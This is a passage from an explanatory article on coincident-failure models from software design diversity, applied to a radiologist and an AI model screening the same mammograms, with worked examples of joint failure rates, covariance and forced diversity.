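# Coincident-failure models from software design diversity applied to a person and a trained model checking the same cases

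## What it means for a person and a model to fail on the same case

A coincident-failure model describes mathematically how often two parts of a system that do the same job fail on the same occasion. Software engineers developed the best-known models in the 1980s for programs that separate teams write to one specification, so that one program can compensate for the other's mistakes. The same problem arises when a person and a trained model (a program that learns its rules from examples) check the same material. Two checkers should miss fewer errors than one, but how many fewer depends on how often they fail together, which can't be determined from their individual failure rates alone.

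In breast cancer screening, for example, a radiologist looks for signs of cancer on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and a model analyses the same images. The practice is spreading. England has launched a trial of AI-assisted screening with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

The radiologist and the model are each a *channel*, one of two or more parts of a system that try to do the same job on the same case. A *case* is one item to judge, here one woman's set of mammograms. A channel either flags a case or passes it. A *miss* is a case that a channel passes but should have flagged, such as a cancer that the radiologist passes as normal. A *false alarm* is a case that a channel flags when there is nothing to find.

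Some kinds of case turn up more often in use than others, and the *case profile* is the set of their probabilities. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in their tutorial *Modelling software design diversity*, write "demand" for case and "demand profile" for case profile, because their standard example is a protection system that acts only when a nuclear reactor gets into trouble.

The *probability of failure per case* is the chance that a channel fails on a case drawn at random from the profile, so it depends on both the channel and the profile. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women at six German screening sites, where doctors eventually confirmed 115 breast cancers. The average radiologist had flagged 76.5% of them and Transpara, a commercial program, had flagged 88.7%, so their separate miss rates were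 23.5% and 11.3%. But the average radiologist had flagged only 7 of the 14 purely lobular invasive cancers, so the same radiologists would have a higher miss rate in a population where that type was more common.

Every miss rate below is a share of the cases that should be flagged, which in cancer screening are the women with cancer. Dividing the average radiologist's 27 misses by all the women screened would give a rate under 0.2%, which would reflect how rare cancer is more than how well radiologists read.

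A *joint failure* is the event that both channels fail on the same case.

### When an alarm from either channel is enough

If the clinic acts on an alarm from either channel, the pair misses a cancer only when both channels miss it. Engineers call this a 1-out-of-2 system. In the reactor example of Littlewood and colleagues, two programs run on separate hardware, and either can trigger a shutdown on its own. Medical statisticians call it the OR rule, or "believe the positive" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

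German screening already works roughly like this, with two people as the channels. Two radiologists read each set of mammograms independently. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a consensus conference discusses any case that at least one of them finds suspicious, and the clinic recalls the woman if the suspicion persists. Lehnen and colleagues added the program as a third channel. It gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and a score of 10 sent the case to the conference. The radiologists did not see the score during their first reading.

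The drawback is more false alarms, since those from every channel go to the conference. The two radiologists alone would have sent 1,403 cases there, and with the program the number rose to 2,264. The conference can also dismiss a correct alarm, so an alarm from either channel is enough to bring a case to the conference but does not guarantee a diagnosis.

In other arrangements, the person makes the final decision. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), a second radiologist saw the marks of a first reader, human or program, and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The second readers dismissed 13 correct marks from the program. The pair can therefore miss a cancer that the program marked, which is a failure of the pair but not a joint failure.

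### Independence, conditional and unconditional

The table shows one way the misses could overlap if a radiologist misses 20% of 1,000 cancers and a model misses 30% of them.

| | Model flags | Model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist flags** | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| **Radiologist misses** | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The radiologist missed 200 of the 1,000 cancers, and the model missed 60 of those 200. That is 30%, the same as the model's miss rate over all 1,000, so for a cancer drawn at random, knowing that the radiologist missed it does not change the probability that the model missed it too. This is called *unconditional independence*. The joint failure rate equals the product of the two miss rates (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 60 in 1,000) only when this condition holds.

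If the model instead misses 120 of those 200 cancers and 180 of the 800 that the radiologist caught, the radiologist still misses 200 in total and the model still misses 300. The joint failure rate doubles to 12%, but nobody could detect the change from the two separate miss rates alone.

*Conditional independence* is the same property for one fixed case. Even for a single mammogram, the radiologist on duty, how alert they are, and which model the clinic has bought can vary. The channels are conditionally independent if, for each mammogram considered on its own, knowing that one channel failed doesn't change the probability that the other did. Keeping the channels separate makes this plausible. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) assumes conditional independence for an idealized setting in which neither the person nor the algorithm has access to the other's output.

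Conditional independence on each mammogram does not imply unconditional independence over a year's mammograms, because some are harder than others. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the word "independent" has several meanings. Littlewood and colleagues complain of its "profligate" use in their field, where it can mean that two teams never spoke to each other or that their programs' failures are statistically independent.

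The medical use of "conditionally independent" can also cause confusion. Fanshawe and colleagues use the term for two tests that are independent *given disease status*, that is, among all patients who have the disease, and separately among all who do not. They call this a strong assumption. A miss rate already counts only the cases with cancer, so for misses, their conditional independence is what the table above illustrates as unconditional independence. Work on people and AI often uses the medical sense. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) adopts it for one of its proofs and notes that similar assumptions are common in the field. The paper also notes that the result can change substantially if the person and the model share systematic failures, such as on particular subpopulations or visual artifacts.

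### Covariance and the limits on the joint rate

The *covariance* of the two channels' misses measures the departure from unconditional independence. In words, it is the joint failure rate minus what multiplication would have given:

covariance = P(both miss) − P(radiologist misses) × P(model misses)

The covariance is 0.06 − 0.06 = 0 in the table and 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06 in the variant with 120 joint failures. A positive covariance means that the misses overlap more than they would by chance, and a negative one means that each channel tends to catch what the other misses. Where conditional independence holds, any covariance must come from differences between the cases, and it is called the *covariance of difficulty*.

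*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for errors of every kind and calls it excess joint error. It can be large. On 3,957 questions about topics such as deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour, unassisted committees of three people were wrong on 37.5% and a model on 34.7%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13.0% of the questions, the product of the two rates, but both were wrong on 22.0%.

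The German mammograms show a smaller gap. One radiologist together with the program would have flagged 96.5% of the cancers and missed 3.5%, whereas multiplying their separate miss rates, 23.5% and 11.3%, gives 2.7%. The difference is about one of the 115 cancers. The true gap is probably larger, because a cancer that both radiologists and the program missed would not have led to a biopsy and so would not be among the 115.

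Even with no knowledge of the covariance, the two separate rates confine the joint rate to a range. Write *a* for the radiologist's miss rate, *b* for the model's and *J* for the joint rate. The four inner cells of the table, as shares of all cancers, are then:

- both miss: *J*
- only the radiologist misses: *a* − *J*
- only the model misses: *b* − *J*
- both flag: 1 − *a* − *b* + *J*

None of these can be negative. The middle two require that *J* be no larger than *a* and no larger than *b*, while the first and last require that it be at least zero and at least *a* + *b* − 1. Hence, whatever the dependence,

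max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

If one channel misses 20% of cases and the other misses 30%, the joint rate, the share of cases that both miss, can be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The lower limit is above zero only when the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. For example, channels that miss 60% and 70% of cases must have a joint rate of at least 30%. At the upper limit, the weaker channel misses every case that the better one misses, so using both catches no more cases than using the better one alone.

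Real pairs sometimes reach the upper limit. Fanshawe and colleagues work through data on a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. Among ten patients with cancer, the first test missed one and the second missed two, including the one the first had missed. The joint miss rate was therefore 10%, the highest the separate rates allow. If the misses were independent, the expected rate would be 2%. Ten patients are far too few to estimate a rate reliably, and repeating the same test is hardly a second kind of check, but the example shows that a second check may catch little that the first missed.

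For very reliable channels, the range of possible joint failure rates is proportionally wider. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, but they could fail together as often as once in 1,000. The reliability of the pair therefore has to be measured, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that one cannot simply combine two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases and claim a system that fails once in a million.

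### A multiplication from 2026

Multiplied failure rates nonetheless appear in current arguments about AI safety. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models identify hazards in scientific laboratories. Its creators had concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy in laboratories because none exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the model as if it worked alone, when what matters is how often the researcher and the model both overlook the same hazard. A table in the paper pairs a person who is right 80% of the time with a model that is right 70% of the time, and gives a joint failure probability of 6.0% (20% × 30%). For a tired person on a night shift, who is right 50% of the time, it gives 15.0% (50% × 30%).

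Radpour's case rests explicitly on "uncorrelated error modes". Radpour describes the most dangerous situation as one where errors are correlated, such as when people defer uncritically to wrong AI output, and calls for benchmarks that measure error correlation directly. Radpour expects little correlation when the model serves as an adviser or auditor, because people overlook hazards through fatigue, inattention and habit, while a language model does not tire.

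That argument is fair for lapses that have nothing to do with the hazard itself. But people also miss some hazards because they are obscure, and the model may miss those too. Radpour does not discuss this. The 6% figure is right only if the model catches 140 of every 200 hazards that the person missed, the same 70% that it catches overall. If the missed hazards are harder than average and the model catches only 80 of every 200, the joint failure rate is 12%. If it catches none, the rate is 20%.

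Radpour's claim is still right about the direction of the effect. As long as someone acts on either alarm and the person works as carefully as before, adding the model cannot raise the miss rate above the person's own 20%. The size of the benefit, however, depends on independence. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) also multiplies miss rates, across successive layers of computer security, but it states next to the formula that it assumes the layers are independent given an attack, so readers can see which assumption to question.

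How often will a person and a trained model miss the same case if they have no contact with each other? And how low a joint failure rate does the available evidence support in a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use)? Two models from software reliability are directly relevant to these questions. Eckhardt and Lee published the first in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller generalised it in 1989. Both models describe pairs of programs and are decades older than the software that now analyses mammograms alongside radiologists. The original work did not examine whether they also apply to a pair that includes a person.

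## How varying difficulty makes independently built channels fail together

Engineers often make hardware more reliable by installing two of the same component. If the components wear out at unrelated times, both are rarely out of order at once, and multiplying their failure rates gives a good estimate of how often that happens. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so an identical copy of a program fails on the same cases. Engineers therefore asked separate teams to write separate programs, hoping that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that, even if the teams have no contact, such programs will on average fail together more often than multiplication predicts, unless every case is equally hard. Their result appeared in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a memorandum from NASA's Langley Research Center,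 and then in the journal version, *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*, in December of that year.

### Two random draws

In the model, both the case that arrives and the program are random. The case follows the case profile. Before a team starts work, nobody knows which mistakes its program will contain, and another team might write something quite different. Eckhardt and Lee therefore treat writing a program as a random draw from a population of possible programs, some more likely than others. The population can be real, such as the work of all the programmers who might take the job, or imaginary, such as the results of repeating the same project many times.

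Once the program and the case are both fixed, nothing is left to chance. The *score function* v(π, x) equals 1 if program π fails on case x and 0 if it handles x correctly. Averaging the score over the population, with each program weighted by its probability P(π), gives a number for each case:

θ(x) = sum over all programs π of P(π) × v(π, x)

θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on x. If 30 out of 100 equally likely programs fail on a case, its θ is 0.3. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the "intensity of coincident errors", and later writers call it the *difficulty function*. A case that looks simple can be difficult in this sense if most programmers use a shortcut that gives the wrong answer for it. Difficulty also depends on the population of programs, so changing how teams develop programs can change which cases are hard.

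### From one failure rate to the joint failure rate

The failure rate of one randomly drawn program is E[θ], the average of θ over the case profile, with each case weighted by how often it occurs.

Now suppose that two teams each write a program without any contact. The model represents this as two independent draws from the same population. On a fixed case x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and because the draws are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

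P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

So the programs are conditionally independent. To get the joint failure rate in use, where the next case is unknown, one averages this over the case profile:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

Multiplying the two programs' failure rates would give (E[θ])², the square of the average, which is generally smaller than the average of the squares. The gap between them is the *variance* of θ, a standard measure of how widely a quantity spreads around its average:

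Var[θ] = E[θ²] − (E[θ])²

Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's central result for two programs:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var[θ]

When two channels come from one population, the covariance of their difficulties is the variance of the difficulty θ. A variance can't be negative, so the joint failure rate is never below the product of the separate rates. The joint rate reaches its upper limit, the failure rate of one program, only if θ is either 0 or 1 on each case, which means that every program fails on the same cases.

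Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two similar coins tossed under the same condition, where neither coin affects the other. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Because the coins share the condition, both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 that independence would give.

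Eckhardt and Lee prove in the memorandum that two programs from the population fail independently, in the unconditional sense, if and only if θ is the same for every case that has a chance of arriving. A low average failure rate does not guarantee independence. If most programs handle most cases correctly and a few programs fail on a few cases, θ varies and the programs cannot fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee point out that anyone who multiplies failure rates implicitly assumes a constant θ, which they consider unlikely in most applications.

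Experiments still use that assumption as a baseline. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems. They compared the number of failures each pair of programs shared with the number expected if each program's failures fell at random among the tests. On ordinary tests, an average of 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8% did. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline treats all tests as equally hard, so they analysed edge cases separately, but difficulty can also vary within each group. The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts such an excess even for programs with nothing in common except the task, so the excess alone does not show that the programs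 influenced each other or had a common origin.

### One failure as evidence of a hard case

Dividing the joint failure rate by the failure rate of the first program gives the probability that the second program fails on a case where the first has failed:

P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ²] / E[θ] = E[θ] + Var[θ] / E[θ]

The second program's ordinary failure rate is E[θ], and the other term is how much higher that rate is on cases where the first program has failed. The rate is higher because the first failure is evidence about the case, not because it causes the second. Littlewood and colleagues write that the first failure suggests "it is probably a difficult demand".

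Littlewood and colleagues made up an example small enough to check every step, with five possible cases and four possible programs. In the table, 1 marks a failure and 0 a success.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of the case** | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 (probability 0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 (probability 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
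| Program 3 (probability 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 (probability 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Difficulty θ** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Programs 1, 2 and 3 all fail on case 4, so its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. Weighting each difficulty by the probability of its case gives the failure rate of one program (case 1 adds nothing):

E[θ] = 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058

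Squaring the difficulties first gives the joint failure rate:

E[θ²] = 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.36 + 0.0045 × 0.49 + 0.0005 × 0.09 = 0.0037

Multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.0058² = 0.0000336, which is about 110 times lower than the joint failure rate of 0.0037. A program fails on fewer than 6 cases in 1,000 overall, but on about 64% (0.0037 / 0.0058) of the cases where another program has failed.

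This happens because a failure by the first program makes it more likely that the case is a hard one. Cases 3 and 4 together make up only 0.85% of all cases, but they account for 96% of a random program's failures. So when the first program fails, the second almost certainly faces a case on which 60% or 70% of the programs in the population fail.

The factor of 110 depends heavily on how many easy cases the profile contains. If case 1, which no program gets wrong, never arrived and the others kept their relative frequencies, the failure rate of one program would be 0.58 and the joint rate 0.37. Multiplication would give 0.34, only slightly too low. The conditional rate would still be 0.64. Cases that never cause a failure increase the relative error from multiplying, but they don't affect how often the second program catches what the first one missed.

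### More than two programs

When one correct program is enough, a system of *n* independently drawn programs fails with probability E[θⁿ]. Adding a program can never raise this probability, but it may lower it only slightly. In the five-case example, the failure rate falls from 0.0058 with one program to 0.0037 with two and 0.0024 with three. If the programs failed independently, the rate with three would be about 0.0000002. Adding programs eliminates failures on the easier cases first, and the failures that remain are mostly on the hardest.

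The same mathematics appears in research on language models that attempt a problem many times. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts as the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula with 1 − *p* as the difficulty. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with *k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average of this chance over many problems can shrink much more slowly, as a power of *k*, if enough problems have success rates close to zero.

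Eckhardt and Lee focused mainly on majority voting, in which a system fails if more than half of its programs fail. Adding programs makes the vote more likely to be right on a case where θ is below 0.5, but more likely to be wrong where θ is above 0.5, because most programs in the population fail on that case. If θ never exceeds 0.5, voting is on average at least as good as using one program, but an average failure rate below 0.5 does not guarantee this.

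They had no data on real difficulty functions, so they invented several to see how much voting would help. In one, no case makes more than 10% of the programs fail, and the average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. Getting the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen under the model. In another, the system is most reliable with seven programs, and adding more makes it less reliable, though still better than a single program. If every case that causes any failures makes 60% of the programs fail, a single program is more reliable than any vote.

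### How well the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that the draw of one program does not affect the draw of the other. In *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) call this the independent sampling assumption and doubt that real projects achieve it. Developers share textbooks and training, and when one team finds an ambiguity in the specification, the manager sends a clarification to every team.

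Not every common influence breaks the independence assumption, as Salako (2012) also argues in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*. If every programmer in the population learned the same flawed method, θ is higher on the cases where that method fails, but the two draws can still be independent. The influences that break the assumption, such as the wording of a clarification, reach both members of a pair but could have turned out differently.

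Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, analyzed one such influence, a set of tests that both teams use to find and correct faults. Suppose every program initially fails on case x, and half of the possible test sets would expose the fault. After testing and correction, each program fails on x with probability 0.5. If the teams use separately chosen test sets, both programs fail on x with probability 0.25. If they use the same set, either both teams find the fault or neither does, so the probability is 0.5. Sharing a test set therefore breaks conditional independence, and for programs from the same population, the joint failure rate is higher than with separate test sets of the same quality.

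Some common influences can still be worthwhile. Popov and Littlewood note that if running tests requires few resources, it may be better to run both test sets on both programs, because removing more faults can outweigh the loss of diversity. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner partly because isolation would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistaken requirements. Salako and Strigini therefore question whether perfect isolation is always best. Isolation removes one source of dependence, but if it also leaves more faults in each program, the pair may fail together more often.

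Eckhardt and Lee also assume that cases arrive independently and that the probability of each kind of case, the case profile, stays the same over time. For a reactor protection system, Littlewood and colleagues find independence reasonable, since emergencies are likely to be months apart. The joint failure rate on the next case depends only on the case profile, not on whether cases are independent. Independence matters for predicting how failures will cluster over a year. A change in the profile is more serious, because it can alter both the mean and the variance of difficulty.

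Finally, all of these results are averages over the pairs of programs that could have been produced, while a user has only one pair. In the five-case example, no actual pair has the average joint failure rate of 0.0037. If one program is program 4 and the other isn't, which happens in 42% of draws, they never fail together. If each is program 2 or 3, which happens in 36% of draws, they fail on exactly the same cases, at a rate of 0.0085. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs can even be negatively dependent although they come from a population with constant θ, just as two heads in two tosses don't prove that a coin is biased.

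### What a second program is worth

Under this model, a second program can still be useful. In Eckhardt and Lee's invented population where at most 10% of programs fail on any one case, one program fails on about 204 cases in a million, and two fail together on about 6 in a million. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates gives 0.04 in a million, which is too low by a factor of almost 150, but the second program still catches about 97% of the first one's failures. In the five-case example, it catches only 36%. Both populations satisfy the same theorem, so an engineer can't tell from the theorem alone which result to expect.

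That depends on θ, and the model provides no way to find θ for a new system. Estimating it directly for even one case would require running many independently written programs on that case, but a two-version project produces only two. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the variance can't be estimated for a new development, although researchers have estimated it in experiments that produced many versions of one program.

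Such experiments have become much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) obtained 48 usable programs from 69 attempts by AI coding agents and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An engineer could use a sample like this to estimate how difficulty varies across cases for programs that such agents write. The sample would be less informative about programs from human teams, who may find different cases hard, and it would not give the joint failure rate of a particular pair of programs.

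Using θ(x)² also assumes that both programs come from the same population. Teams that use different languages or methods may have different difficulty functions, in which case the excess over the product of the two failure probabilities is no longer a variance and can be negative. Salako still considers the single-population model more appropriate for a cautious assessor, because there is no obvious way to measure how much two real development processes differ.

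## When the two channels are built in different ways

Managers of software projects often have teams work in different ways, such as using different programming languages or test procedures, so that the teams find different cases hard. Engineers call this *forced diversity*, and Littlewood and colleagues give the flight control software of the Airbus A320 as an industrial example. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to cover forced diversity.

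### Two difficulty functions

Littlewood and Miller treat a method as a set of constraints on how a team works. The constraints make some programs more likely and rule others out, so each method has its own probability distribution over the possible programs. Averaging the score function over method A's distribution gives θ_A(x), the probability that a program drawn at random from that distribution fails on case x. Method B's distribution gives θ_B(x) in the same way.

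If the teams have no contact, the two probabilities multiply on any fixed case, as before:

P(both fail on x) = θ_A(x) × θ_B(x)

Averaging over the case profile gives the joint failure rate in use:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B]

Subtracting the product of the two separate failure rates leaves the covariance of difficulty, so:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If both teams use the same method, θ_A and θ_B are the same function θ. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's (E[θ])² + Var[θ]. If the methods differ, the covariance can be negative, unlike a variance.

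Suppose cases come in two equally common kinds, and programs built with method A fail with probability 0.3 on the first kind and 0.1 on the second. The table pairs method A with three possible versions of method B. Programs from method A and from each version of B fail on 20% of cases on average, so multiplying the two failure rates gives 0.04 for every pair.

| Difficulty for B on the two kinds | Joint failure rate | Covariance |
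|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Both teams struggle with the same cases in the top row and with opposite cases in the bottom row. The middle row shows that the covariance is zero if difficulty is constant for either method. Even when programs from both methods have faults, the joint failure rate is zero if every case has zero difficulty for at least one method.

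If an engineer knew that the covariance was negative, the product of the two failure rates would be a safe overestimate of the joint rate. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. A manager who knew that method A was strong on one class of cases could look for a method B that was strong on the rest, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that managers seldom know this. Managers' knowledge is usually about how often people make mistakes rather than how often those mistakes lead to failures in use.

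The formula also assumes that nothing unpredictable influences both teams. Salako and Strigini add a third term, the covariance that such influences create on each case, averaged over all cases. This term can also be negative. Suppose that one of two algorithms gives the wrong answer on case x, and that each team independently picks an algorithm at random. Both programs then fail on x a quarter of the time. If the manager lets the teams choose but requires their choices to differ, each program still has a 50% chance of failing on x, but exactly one of them fails, so they never fail together.

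### Exchanging cases and programs

Littlewood and Miller also found an exact duality between choosing a case and choosing a program. Recall the table of scores in the five-case example, with a row for each program and a column for each case. Averaging down a column gives the difficulty of a case. Averaging along a row gives the failure rate of a program, φ(π). The Eckhardt–Lee formula describes two random programs that handle the same case. Exchanging rows and columns gives a formula for one random program that handles two independently drawn cases:

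P(the program fails on both cases) = E[φ²] = (E[φ])² + Var[φ]

The four programs in the example have failure rates of 0.0055, 0.0085, 0.0085 and 0.0005. A randomly drawn program fails on a given case with probability 0.0058, but if it has already failed once, it fails on the next case with probability 0.0080. The first failure suggests that the program is poor, just as a failure in the original model suggests that the case is hard. When one program fails on a case, the probability that a second fails on the same case rises much more, to 64%, because the cases differ in difficulty much more than these programs differ in quality.

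### Spreading methods over several channels

Suppose a manager has two methods and needs a pair of programs in which one correct program is enough. Write q_AA for the average joint failure rate of two A programs, q_BB for two B programs and q_AB for one of each. A square is never negative, so

0 ≤ E[(θ_A − θ_B)²] = q_AA + q_BB − 2 × q_AB

q_AB is therefore at most halfway between q_AA and q_BB. If q_AA and q_BB are equal, the mixed pair is at least as good as either, as Littlewood and Miller had already proved. Salako concludes that an assessor with no reason to prefer two A programs to two B programs, or the reverse, should favour one of each if the costs are similar.

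The condition concerns pairs, and equal failure rates for single programs are not enough. Littlewood and colleagues go too far when they write that, with those rates fixed, a pair from two methods is always more reliable on average than a pair from one. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, with difficulties of 0.10 and 0.20 for method A and 0.05 and 0.25 for method B. Single programs from both methods fail on 15% of cases. But two A programs fail together on 2.5% of cases, a mixed pair on 2.75% and two B programs on 3.25%. The B programs' failures are more concentrated on the harder kind, so replacing one program in an A pair with a B program makes the pair less reliable.

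For larger systems in which one correct program is enough, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, the best design uses every available method and spreads them as evenly as possible. With five channels and three methods, AABBC is better than AAABC. Comparing AAABC with ABBBC, which swaps the roles of A and B, shows why. These two designs have the same failure rate if the methods are interchangeable. On any case, they fail with probabilities θ_A³θ_Bθ_C and θ_Aθ_B³θ_C. AABBC fails with probability θ_A²θ_B²θ_C, which is never more than the average of those two, because θ_Aθ_B is never more than (θ_A² + θ_B²)/2.

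No such rule holds for majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues report that with three equally reliable methods, a vote among one program from each can be worse than a vote among three programs from a single method. The single-method vote can in turn be worse than three copies of one program. As an invented example, suppose 97% of cases never cause a failure and three other kinds of case make up 1% each. Method A has a difficulty of 0.9 on kinds 1 and 2, method B on kinds 2 and 3, and method C on kinds 1 and 3. All other difficulties are zero.

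| Three voting channels | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Three copies of one program | 1.80% |
| Three separately written programs from one method | 1.94% |
| One program from each method | 2.43% |

On each of the hard kinds, two of the three methods usually produce programs that fail, and these outvote the correct one. If one correct program were enough, the system with all three methods would never fail.

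### When the second method is weaker

If a manager has one good method, choosing a second that is as different from it as possible can backfire. The table shows difficulties for four invented methods, again with two equally common kinds of case.

| Method | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Failure rate of one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
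| D | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.105 |

Programs from method A fail mostly on kind 1 and programs from method B mostly on kind 2, so their covariance is negative (−0.008), while two A programs have a positive covariance (0.0016). Yet an AB pair fails together on 1.6% of cases, about three times as often as an AA pair (0.52%), because B programs fail more often overall. Even on kind 1, which B programs handle better than kind 2, they fail twice as often as A programs. Salako notes that whenever one method is at least as good as another on every case, two programs from the better method are at least as good as a mixed pair. An AB pair is still much better than a single A program, which fails on 6% of cases, but adding a second A program would be better than adding a B program.

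Choosing the methods with the best individual programs can also be a mistake. C and D programs each fail more often than A programs, but a CD pair fails together on only 0.2% of cases. Littlewood and colleagues describe both possibilities and conclude that managers don't usually have the statistical knowledge about the methods needed to predict which will occur.

A manager who cannot tell which of two methods is better may still gain from forcing two teams to use different ones. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) compares this with letting each team choose. It uses the probability that both programs contain faults, since a pair with one fault-free program never fails. Suppose a program built with method A is faulty with probability 0.1, and one built with method B with probability 0.4. If the manager requires one of each,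 both are faulty with probability 0.04. If each team tosses a coin to choose its method, each program is faulty with probability 0.25, and both are with probability 0.0625. By this measure, forcing diversity is never worse than coin tosses, whatever the two methods' probabilities. But if both teams would have chosen A anyway, forcing diversity raises the probability that both programs are faulty from 0.01 to 0.04.

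### Two measured correlations

Littlewood and Miller looked for negative covariance in two sets of experimental data. They computed the correlation between difficulty functions, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The correlation was positive for the Knight–Leveson experiment, in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs to one specification. It was negative for an experiment by Knight and Ammann on *error seeding*, which means deliberately planting errors in programs.

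Littlewood and colleagues call the negative result "rather a contrived one" without explaining why. A likely reason is that with planted errors, the pattern of failures depends on how the researchers planted them rather than on what separate teams find difficult. The result still shows that negative correlation is possible. The researchers needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other to show this, and Littlewood and colleagues say such data will never be available outside experiments.

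Popov and colleagues give figures for the Knight–Leveson programs, treating the two universities as two development methods. The nine programs from Virginia failed on an average of 433 cases in a million, and the 18 from California on 837. If failures were independent, a pair with one program from each university would fail together on an average of 0.36 cases in a million. The actual average was 10.9, about 30 times as high. The average single program still failed 64 times as often as the average pair. Popov and colleagues consider the use of two universities a very weak form of forced diversity, so the positive covariance is little evidence of what stronger measures could achieve.

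They also warn against applying either ratio to other projects. If both groups' programs became 100 times more reliable, the two ratios would give conflicting predictions. If the joint failure rate stayed 30 times higher than multiplication predicts, it would fall to about one in a billion. If it stayed 64 times lower than the average program's failure rate, it would fall to about one in ten million. No theory gives a reason to prefer either ratio.

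### From the average pair to a specific pair

These figures are averages over the 162 pairs that someone could form from nine programs and 18. For one pair of known programs, the scores v_A(x) and v_B(x) are each 0 or 1, and only the next case is uncertain. The failure rates of the two programs are P_A = E[v_A] and P_B = E[v_B]. Both programs fail on x exactly when v_A(x) × v_B(x) = 1, so

P(both fail) = E[v_A × v_B] = P_A × P_B + Cov(v_A, v_B)

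This has the same form as the Littlewood–Miller formula, with the scores of two actual programs in place of the difficulties of two methods. Salako and Strigini note that a score can also be a probability if a channel's response to the same case can vary, as a person's may.

The joint failure rate of a specific pair of programs is the total probability of the cases on which both fail. In the five-case example, programs 1 and 2 both fail only on case 4, so their joint rate is 0.0045. The product of their failure rates is about 0.00005, so nearly all of the joint rate is covariance. Programs 1 and 4 never fail together, so their covariance is slightly negative.

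If the teams work independently, the covariance of difficulty is the average covariance across all possible pairs of programs, weighted by each pair's probability. Although that average was positive for the Knight–Leveson programs, Popov and colleagues found a positive correlation in only 36 of the 162 pairs. In 54 pairs, both programs failed on some cases but never on the same one, so the correlation was negative. In the remaining 72, at least one program never failed in a million test cases, so the covariance was zero. Hardly any pair was therefore close to the average of 10.9 joint failures in a million cases. There were no joint failures in 126 pairs, and the other 36 averaged about 49, with a maximum of 323.

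Salako offers a possible explanation for why the failing programs either had no failures in common or were positively correlated. The covariance of a specific pair equals

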